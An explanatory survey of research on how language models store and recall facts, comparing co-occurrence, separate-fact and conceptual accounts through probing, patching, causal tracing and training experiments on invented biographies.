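# Do language models learn facts, concepts or only surface associations from training text?

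## Three possible answers and how to tell them apart

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text. Once trained, it can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody entered that fact by hand and the prompt does not contain it. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for the information a model can produce from its trained weights alone. Models have a great deal of it, but researchers disagree about the form it takes. That form determines whether a model that answers one phrasing of a question will answer another, and whether a correction to one fact will carry over to related facts.

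The training task is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

$$p(w_1,\ldots,w_N)=\prod_t p(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})$$

The training procedure then adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text, and finetuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Neither requires the network to store facts in a particular way, because any internal arrangement that makes "Paris" likely in the right places will lower the prediction error. At least three different arrangements would do this.

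The simplest answer is that models learn word co-occurrence. "France", "capital" and "Paris" appear near each other in many documents, and the weights might record little more than that. An n-gram model, the oldest kind of language model, works this way. It counts which word followed each short run of words, and it has no representation of the things those words refer to. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "The best pet is a", after which such a model compares the counts for "dog" and "cat".

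The second answer is that the model learns separate facts. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). On this view, the network works like a lookup table that takes the subject and relation and returns the object. The entry is about France and applies across many wordings, but it has no link to the entries for France's currency or the river that runs through Paris.

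The third answer is that models learn conceptually organised knowledge. On this view, the English name for France, the Japanese name and an indirect description all activate the same internal representation, which is linked to representations of Europe, republics and capital cities. Beckmann and Queloz divide this into levels, in which a model first forms concepts, then links them into facts, and sometimes finds a compact principle that replaces many memorised cases.

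Asking the model for the capital of France will not show which of the three answers is correct. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) proposes comparing the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability) of "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after the prompt, and treats a low value for "Paris" as a sign that the model has encoded the association. That interpretation is correct, but all three answers predict a low value.

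### Two early positions

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), the classic statement of the second answer, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues asked whether a language model could replace a database of triplets such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). By their definition, a model knows this fact if it correctly fills the gap in "Dante was born in ___". They wrote one such template for each relation and checked whether the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. The best model was BERT-large, a 2018 Google model that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides. It was right on 32.3% of some 34,000 facts from Wikidata. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital, but 24.3% on many-to-many relations, barely above the 22% achieved by always guessing the relation's most common objects.

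Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT might owe its score to co-occurrence patterns between subjects and objects. They also found that accuracy rose with how often the object appeared in the training text, but not with how often the subject did, which is consistent with a lean towards common answers.

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added a negation to the same prompts or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT's accuracy fell steeply under such changes, according to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature. If BERT worked like a lookup table for facts about birds, the stray word should have made no difference. The review also reports that further supervised training made the models much more robust, so the weakness may be due more to BERT's training than to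 a general limit of language models.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues from theory that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Bender and Koller define form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to evoke. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands, learns to predict their replies and then impersonates one of them. It manages small talk but fails when the other speaker, facing a bear, asks what weapon she could make from some sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller list the claim by Petroni and colleagues that models "recall factual knowledge" among the field's overclaims, if "recall" is meant in the human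 sense.

Bender and Koller's thesis concerns how words connect to the world outside language, which is a broader question than what a model stores. Even if a model held a well-organised network of concepts, they could reply that the network is only a reflection of meaning in form. Experiments can settle how much structure text alone puts into the weights, and the evidence on this has changed since 2020. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) tested whether models separate properties that things have because of the kind of thing they are from properties that they merely tend to have. Earlier models' judgments followed how common the property was, and the distinction disappeared once the analysis controlled for that. GPT-4, released in 2023, did make the distinction. The study offers this as proof that text can in principle teach it, but leaves open what in GPT-4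 makes the difference. Answering that requires examining the model's internals.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each token is the residual stream. If $h$ is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes (apart from a rescaling step)

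$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Each component of the model adds its output to the residual stream, so *Weight Patching* (2026) can treat each attention head, and even each MLP neuron, as a separate contribution to the stream. This makes experiments on single components possible.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query at the current token and a key at each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's information the head copies into the current token's stream. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" can copy information from the stream at "France".

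Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token's vector at a time. They project it into a larger space, suppress the weak activations there, and project the result back. Beckmann and Queloz describe how this could hold a fact. Suppose a direction in the vector space corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge (researchers call such a direction a feature). The weights of the second projection can then add an "in San Francisco" component to the output when the input has a strong bridge component. The same mechanism could link France to Paris. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

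Models appear to represent more features than they have neurons by using directions in activation space that overlap slightly. One neuron therefore contributes to many features, which complicates most attempts to locate a fact.

### Four tools and their limits

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. For example, they might train one to identify a city's country from the vector for its name, using several hundred cities. If the probe succeeds on cities it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain information about the country, but the model may not use that information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents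 the word. Probes can also pick up accidental correlations.

Ablation is a cruder and more direct method, in which researchers switch off some components and see which answers disappear. If the model can no longer answer "Paris" but still answers "Rome" and "Madrid", the disabled components helped produce the missing answer. But neurons serve many concepts, each spread over many neurons, so switching some off seldom affects only one function. Millière and Buckner point out that this makes the result hard to interpret. A null result is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may supply the same answer.

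Activation patching replaces a component's output where ablation deletes it. Millière and Buckner explain it with the capital of France:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save all internal vectors. The output is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". The output is "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but overwrite one component's vector with the saved one from the France run.

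If the output now shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information that causes the answer. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a common variant in which the second run uses the original prompt with noise added, and the third restores clean vectors piece by piece. Patching gives causal evidence, which a probe cannot, but it misses whatever the two prompts have in common. Both prompts above ask for a capital, so patching a component that handles only the relation "capital of" would have little effect. Finding where "Paris" enters the stream also doesn't show whether it came from a single table entry or a web of concepts.

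Training on invented facts addresses a different problem, which is that pretraining text is so large that it may well contain a test question or a paraphrase of it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse than its reported results on programming-contest problems that were missing from its training data. The problem is especially severe for a subject like Paris, because almost any rewording or inference about the city is likely to be somewhere on the web. So experimenters make up people, places and companies, train a model on statements about them, and ask questions whose answers cannot have been in its other training text. They also control how often each fact appears, and in what words and order. The drawback is that most such experiments use finetuning, and a model may not store facts learned late and in small amounts the same way it stores facts learned in pretraining.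 *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) cites earlier work in which models struggled to learn new facts by finetuning at all. A failure may therefore result from the training method. Some researchers avoid this by pretraining a small model from scratch on invented facts, but they then have to argue that large models behave similarly.

### What each answer predicts

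Researchers can distinguish the answers with five tests: rewording a question about a fact, reversing the question, combining the fact with another, revising the fact, and examining how the model's internal vectors are arranged.

| Test | Word co-occurrence | Separate facts | Conceptually organised knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording: "France is governed from ___" | Success depends on how close the wording is to the training text; stray words can mislead | Success, if the wording leads to the right subject and relation | Success, also when the question only describes France |
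| Reversal: "Paris is the capital of ___" | Success if only nearness counts, failure if word order counts | Failure, unless training also stored the reverse entry | Success |
| Combination: "The capital of France lies on the river ___" | Success only if "Seine" often appears near the words of the question | Two lookups, so success is sure only if the model writes down "Paris" in between | Success without writing anything down |
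| Revision: the capital moves to Lyon | Change only in wordings close to the new text | Change in this fact under all wordings; related facts stay as they were | Change in related facts too, such as where the ministries are |
| Layout of vectors | Words that share contexts lie close together | Positions carry no information about how entities are related | Positions reflect relations, including some that no text stated |

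Success in the reversal row does not prove that a model has learned concepts. Loose co-occurrence is symmetric, since "Paris" appears near "France" exactly as often as "France" appears near "Paris". Failure is more informative. Models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot use it in the other. This result, known as the reversal curse, counts against the conceptual answer, at least for the facts on which it occurs.

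Combination tests depend on whether the model may use a chain of thought, meaning reasoning it writes out before answering. Once the model has written "Paris", the question about the river becomes a single lookup, so a model that has only separate facts can pass. The test is more informative when intermediate text is forbidden. Even then, a pass is inconclusive, because a later layer might do a lookup on what an earlier layer found. Another form of the test is inference from a category to its members. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* reports a finding from a 2024 survey by Chang and Bergen that early language models could not reliably infer "robins can fly" from "a robin is a bird".

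To revise a fact in a model, researchers either train the model on new text or change its weights directly, which is called knowledge editing. The method affects how to interpret the result, because a poor edit can leave related facts unchanged even if the model had linked them to the edited fact.

More than one of the three answers can also be true of the same model. Beckmann and Queloz review evidence that language models memorise some passages word for word, use n-gram statistics, and also form features for entities and properties. They suggest asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task. A model may well store the capital of France, which pretraining text states in thousands of ways, differently from the name of a village mayor who appears in a single document.

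The balance can also shift during training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) followed models as they learned from child-directed speech in which some tokens described the surroundings and others were spoken words. At each stage of training, it measured how much a matching description helped the model predict a spoken word, and how much of that gain simple co-occurrence counts explained. Early in training, the models relied on co-occurrence. Later improvements diverged from the counts, so tests early and late in training can support different answers about the same words.

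## How training on text produces a fact that the model can state

To study how a model learns facts, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography used six sentences to give the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Each sentence had about 50 possible templates.

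### Memorising a text without being able to use it

Once a model had learned the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" This taught the model how to answer such questions. They then asked it about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the pretraining text.

In the basic version, each person had a single biography, repeated hundreds of times in training. The model predicted the first token of each attribute from the preceding text of the biography with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model five times the size also failed after 1,350 passes through the data. Accuracy was higher, at 33%, for birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name.

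Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Varying sentence order helped more than varying wording. Five rewordings in a fixed order gave 41% accuracy, while five shuffles of the same six sentences gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li probed for each attribute at successive points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%. The model had therefore stored the employer, but it needed the preceding text, including the birth date, university and major, to retrieve it. A question that gave only the person's name was not enough. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, the probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of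 them, because shuffling makes the name the only cue that always precedes the attribute. A fact triplet can be looked up by its subject alone, but next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a model will store facts that way.

Not every rare fact has to appear in many versions. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, accuracy also rose for people with a single biography. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining from the start had a similar effect, with 86.6% accuracy on the other half without any rewording. Models built like BERT mostly failed even with varied text, so the poor results that Petroni and colleagues got from BERT may be weak evidence about newer models.

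Later experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li with 20 million people and a billion-parameter model gave similar results. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found that rewording helps less with more complex material. They continued training OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training). The new material came from 36 recent computer science papers, US appellate opinions and medical case reports, and all runs used the same number of tokens on it. Some runs repeated the original document, some added nine paraphrases, and others used only retellings as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. Researchers vary genre in a similar way when they teach a model a false claim through generated documents.

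In the runs closest to real pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model started at 41.3% on multiple-choice questions that required an inference from the document. It reached 42.1% with repetition, 41.7% with paraphrases and 50.9% with retellings alone. On questions about stated facts, it started at 34.3% and reached 37.2%, 37.5% and 42.3% respectively. The retellings contained the answer phrases less often than the originals did, so extra exposure to the answers cannot explain the gain. However, a model trained only on retellings assigned a lower probability to the exact missing words in fill-in sentences. A 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the retellings.

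Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases helped when the batch (the set of texts a model processes between weight updates) was small. Batch size may explain why earlier studies had conflicting results on paraphrases. In one of those studies, Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted fictional facts into pretraining at intervals. Each exposure made the model a little better at stating the fact, but the gain then decayed, so repetition matters as well as variety.

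### From common answers to facts about one person

Allen-Zhu and Li mostly compared finished models. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow the learning itself. They measured the model's error on the attribute words, in sentences whose templates it had not seen for that person. They also calculated the lowest error possible for a model that knows how common each answer is but knows nothing about individuals. This is the entropy of the answers,

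$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of people with the value $a$, such as "Shanghai" for birthplace. To get below $H$, a model must know something about particular people.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the error fell to $H$, and the model completed a sentence about a birthplace with a plausible city, whoever the sentence was about. In the second, a long plateau, the error stayed at $H$. In the third, the error fell again as the model linked names to attributes. The number of steps before the plateau ended was proportional to about $N^{0.81}$, where $N$ is the number of people, so doubling the number of people increased it by about 75%.

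The attention layers change during the plateau, even though the score does not. To predict a birthplace, the model has to move information from the person's name to the position just before the answer. Until its attention heads do this, the correction for a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the layers that process the name.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving a model's attention patterns at various points in training and imposing them on a new model, which learned everything else from scratch. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first model's plateau. It did worse with patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps than with those of an untrained model. Early in training, attention goes mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which are enough to guess a common answer. Learning to guess this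 way therefore slows down the later learning that replaces guessing.

How often each person appeared also mattered. Zucchet and colleagues gave the person at rank $i$ a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0$ everyone appears equally often, and $\alpha=1$ is Zipf's law, the steep distribution typical of words in natural text. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Their explanation is that the model can develop its recall mechanism on a few frequent people and then use it for everyone else, which may also account for part of the celebrity effect. But the model then took longer to learn the rarer people. Training on a small group first and then on the whole population worked better than either fixed distribution.

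As soon as the model began to learn individuals' attributes, it also began to confidently assign wrong ones to names it had never seen, although it was less confident than with familiar names. Within a few hundred steps of finetuning on new people, the model lost much of what it knew about the old ones and had learned very little about the new. Including old biographies in the finetuning text helped only partly. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that new associations corrupt old ones in the MLP layers, because attention patterns stayed stable throughout and a toy network without attention showed the same rapid loss of knowledge.

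The models had 44 million parameters, and the attributes were random. One person's attributes didn't help to predict another's, so there were no concepts to learn beyond the types of attribute. The experiment shows how a model moves from giving common answers to recalling separate facts, but it could not test whether a model goes on to learn concepts.

### Text that allows a shortcut

A model can link a name to the right answer even if it has learned only that the two appear together. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tried to distinguish this from knowing the fact by teaching models the same facts through two kinds of text. They invented 20 pairs of facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lions. They finetuned LLaMA 3 8B, LLaMA 3 70B and Gemma 7B on these facts.

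The text they called Narrative stated each fact directly, in ten wordings. The text they called Referencing did so only through a temporary attribute. With real names in place of invented ones, a passage might give London the colour red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then state that the capital of France is green. The colours held only within that passage. Zhang and colleagues count a text as having statistical co-occurrence if the right object $t$ appears with the subject $h$ and relation $r$ more often than any other object does:

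$$p(t,r,h)>p(t',r,h)\quad\text{for all } t'\neq t$$

Narrative text meets this condition. In the colour passage, London and Rome appear with France exactly as often as Paris does, so the model cannot identify the capital from word counts. To predict "green", the model has to connect France with Paris.

The first test compared the probabilities that the finetuned models gave to certain words. The comparison ratio divides the probability of the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is" by that of a random other city. The negation ratio divides the probability of the right city after "is" by its probability after "is not". A model that has learned only which words go together should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1, whose logarithm is 0. After Narrative training, LLaMA 3 8B had log ratios of 13.6 and 0.003, so the right city was about as likely after "is not"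 as after "is". After Referencing training, the log ratios were 2.1 and 3.4. BERT also had trouble with negation, and LLaMA 3, a much later model, showed the same weakness when it learned from plain statements.

The models then answered five kinds of question. In the table, Zhang and colleagues' results are percentages of correct answers.

| Question | 8B, Narrative | 8B, Referencing | 70B, Narrative | 70B, Referencing |
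|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 42.5 | 100 |
| Reversed: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 36.2 | 95.0 |
| Indirect: which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 61.0 | 94.0 |
| Two-hop: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 35.0 | 91.2 |

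The larger model did no better after Narrative training. Both sizes scored only a little above chance on the indirect question, which has two possible answers, even though training had included ten wordings of each fact. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, because they tested the direct question, and the Narrative models scored 100% on that. Varied wording was enough for the models to state the fact when asked, but not to use it as a step in an inference.

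Zhang and colleagues reset the finetuned weights to their original values one layer after another to find which layers held each kind of learning. After Narrative training, direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third of the layers. After Referencing training, both depended on the lowest third. They then trained a model on Narrative text, reset the upper two thirds of its layers and trained it on the same text again. For LLaMA 3 8B, this raised multiple-choice accuracy from 58.2% to 71.3% and two-hop accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%.

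Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that models learn co-occurrence faster, and that it is enough to minimize the training error on Narrative text. After that, nothing pushes the model to learn more. Resetting the upper layers raises the error again, so the lower layers can continue learning. However, which layers are trained matters less than this explanation suggests. When only the lowest third of the layers could change from the start, the models did not improve overall, probably because those layers then learned the co-occurrence.

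Another problem with the comparison is that the Referencing text may have trained the skill that the two-hop questions test. To finish the sentence about the capital's colour, a model must recall Paris without writing it and then recall the city's colour. This text may also have favoured the lower layers, since the model needs the city early enough for later layers to find the colour. The high scores on reversed and multiple-choice questions are harder to explain this way. The advantage was smaller with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where LLaMA 3 8B answered 74.6% of multi-hop questions after Referencing training and 61.3% after training on plain statements. Zhang and colleagues studied only finetuning and only these two styles of text, whereas pretraining text mixes direct statements with many indirect references.

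### Checkpoints of openly released models

Researchers can now look for similar changes in large models trained on ordinary text, because some developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but OLMo-2's pretraining text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. At each checkpoint, they tested whether the number of mentions so far, the order of the names in the question, or the true values best predicted the model's choices.

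The OLMo-2 models first chose the name that had appeared more often in their training text, and later the name in a fixed position in the question. On the question of area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to follow the true values after about 400 billion tokens of training, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept choosing by position. At the earliest checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of its choice in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those nine, so the models were not using partial knowledge of the answers.

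Chan and colleagues could change the training data only for small models, which they trained from scratch on ordinary text with added comparison sentences. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data, the models never got past the position stage. At 0.1%, they learned to compare the true values. When all countries appeared equally often, the frequency stage was weaker and the models gave correct answers sooner. This is compatible with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that unequal frequencies shorten the plateau, because they also found that unequal frequencies slow the learning of rare individuals.

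Other checkpoint studies suggest that models can forget facts they have learned. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and found that a model both learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training OLMo models on new documents. In some runs, factual accuracy rose to as much as 49% on the second pass and then fell within a few more passes, while the error in predicting the text kept falling. When a model counts as having learned a fact may also depend on the question format, which *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested over 105 checkpoints.

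### A stage, a fallback or the end state

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* provides the clearest case of co-occurrence as a stage, because it found that models trained on child-directed speech first relied on co-occurrence counts and then shifted away from them. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so the models had to learn from the text that, for example, the two tokens for "book" belonged together. The same shift appeared in transformers given images instead of scene descriptions. LSTMs, an older type of network, kept relying on the counts and gained little from the descriptions. In the transformers, attention heads in the middle layers carried information from the scene to the speech. Switching off these heads made the spoken words harder to predict, while switching off random heads had almost no effect.

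The declining influence of the counts is weaker evidence than the attention heads. The models may eventually have learned rare words as thoroughly as common ones, in which case the counts would explain less even if the models had learned every pair from co-occurrence. But the heads show that the later models had a mechanism for using the connection, and the LSTM shows that exposure to the pairs alone does not produce one.

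Models that have passed this stage still favor frequent answers. In the small models of Chan and colleagues, accuracy late in training was still higher when the right answer was also the more frequent name. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that models give Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears so often near "Canada". *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reviews a finding that frequent knowledge can suppress the recall of related but rarer facts. The model may therefore have stored Ottawa as well, but fail to recall it because Canada is more strongly associated with Toronto.

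A model does not progress beyond co-occurrence when co-occurrence already predicts the text as well as the model can manage. That happened with the Narrative text of Zhang and colleagues, and something similar happened with the smaller OLMo-2 models, which kept using a positional shortcut. Training on text that the shortcut could not predict usually helped in these experiments, whereas more repetition or a larger model did not reliably help. Pretraining data contains plenty of such text about the capital of France but almost none about a village mayor who appears in one document. The model's best chance of learning facts about the mayor is to apply what it has learned from people with many biographies.

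## How a stored fact is recalled inside the network

The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" doesn't contain the word "German", so a model that gives this answer must get it from its weights. The usual account of how this happens dates from 2022 and 2023:

1. The name takes up several tokens. In the first layers, attention heads copy information from the earlier ones to the last one, so that its vector represents Angela Merkel and not just the end of a surname.
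2. MLP layers add information about her to this vector, which might include politics, Berlin and the German language.
3. Attention heads copy the relation, "mother tongue", to the last token of the prompt, "is". Heads in later layers then copy the language, rather than the city or the profession, from the name to "is".

On this account, the model first looks up the person, then selects the fact. Some parts of the account have better evidence than others, and a 2026 study found that the second step is much less orderly than described in the list.

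### MLP layers as key-value memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the two projections in an MLP layer together have almost the same form as a lookup in a memory:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ from the first projection and a value $v_i$ from the second. The product $x\cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ matches the key, and $f$ sets negative products to zero. The output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by how well its key matches $x$. A neuron whose key matches "Angela Merkel" could therefore have a value that makes "German" more likely.

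Geva and colleagues studied what real keys match in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 concerned wording, such as a key in the first layer that matched text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers more often concerned the topic, such as a key in the last layer that matched text about television shows.

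Single pairs rarely determined a layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every pair in it. Many of the exceptions involved very common words such as "the" and "of".

The formula is still in use, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). But it describes the arithmetic of an MLP layer, which is the same whatever the layer has learned, so it doesn't show that a key stands for a person and a value for a fact about that person. The keys that the students examined matched patterns in text, and in the lower layers many of these patterns were close to the n-grams that the co-occurrence view predicts.

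### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, is the variant of activation patching that uses noise. They first ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its vectors. They ran it again with noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In further runs they kept the noise but restored a single clean vector. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

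$$\mathrm{IE}=P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, one vector restored})-P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

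In another test, Meng and colleagues restored an early vector while holding the later MLP outputs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring vectors above the middle layers mostly still worked. Recall therefore depends on what the middle MLP layers do to the subject's vector. They proposed that these layers take in a subject and output memorised properties of it, and that any fact could be stored equally well in any of them. They tested this with a method called ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting the weights of a single layer.

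Causal tracing is stronger evidence for the token position and the role of MLP layers than for storage in a single layer. The vector at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers added, so restoring it doesn't show which layer supplied "Seattle". Even the best single vector recovered less than half of the lost probability. An average over 1,000 facts could also obscure differences between individual facts.

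### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the full three-step account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), using about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which that model answered correctly.

To trace how information moves through the network, researchers blocked attention from the last token to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject.

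To see what the subject's vector contained at that point, they then converted it into a ranking of words, as the model does with its final vector. They counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

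This measure cannot separate facts about a subject from words that often occur near its name, because a Wikipedia paragraph contains both. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The MLP layers clearly add related material to the subject's vector, but some of it looks more like loose association than fact.

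The last step is more selective. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer at the last token. The same answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were not just copying the subject's most prominent association. For MLP layers at the last token, the figure was 31.3%.

Some of the heads also seem to store facts. When attention produced the answer, a head's weights linked the subject's tokens directly to that answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) likewise describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms.

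The roles of MLP and attention layers also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that models based on Alibaba's Qwen relied more on attention.

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This seems to leave the sites of recall in place. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a variant of causal tracing on Llama-3.1-8B before and after this training. They asked the model to judge pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and patched vectors from the true one into the false one. The maps of influential positions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The comparison set every effect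 in the lower half of the range to zero, so it shows that the main peaks stayed in place but gives little information about weaker contributions.

### One map for many subjects

The three-step account explains how information moves, but the subject's vector could still hold each fact in its own arbitrary form. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether facts of the same kind have a common form. They asked whether one linear map per relation could replace everything the model does between the subject's vector $s$ and the final vector $o$ that produces the answer:

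$$o\approx \beta W s+b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every subject of the relation, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Hernandez and colleagues calculated $W$ from the model itself by measuring how small changes in $s$ change $o$ for eight example subjects and averaging the results. They did not train $W$ to give right answers. They then applied the map to other subjects and checked how often it gave the same first token as the full model.

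The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and included only facts the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the model for a majority of subjects. For others, it failed almost completely. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of these answers. Failures were most common when the answers were names of people or companies.

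A map that works for new subjects is evidence that the model organises facts by relation. When a map finds the capitals of new countries, it means that the vectors for many countries encode the capital in a similar way. If the model stored only separate facts, the vector for France might encode "Paris" in one direction and the vector for Japan might encode "Tokyo" in an unrelated one, and a map calculated from eight other countries would fail for both. The map failed when Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, so the early layers must produce the common format, which is not a property of the names themselves.

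The model also uses this format. By inverting the map, Hernandez and colleagues calculated how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet":

$$\Delta s=W^{-1}(o_{\text{guitar}}-o_{\text{trumpet}})$$

Across relations, such changes tended to succeed more often when the map approximated the model more closely (correlation 0.84). The maps could also recover a fact when the model's own output would have been wrong. Given a prompt in which the false claim that Oslo is the capital of England appeared twice, GPT-J would normally repeat "Oslo". On a large set of such prompts, the model almost never ranked the true answer first, but the map ranked it first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

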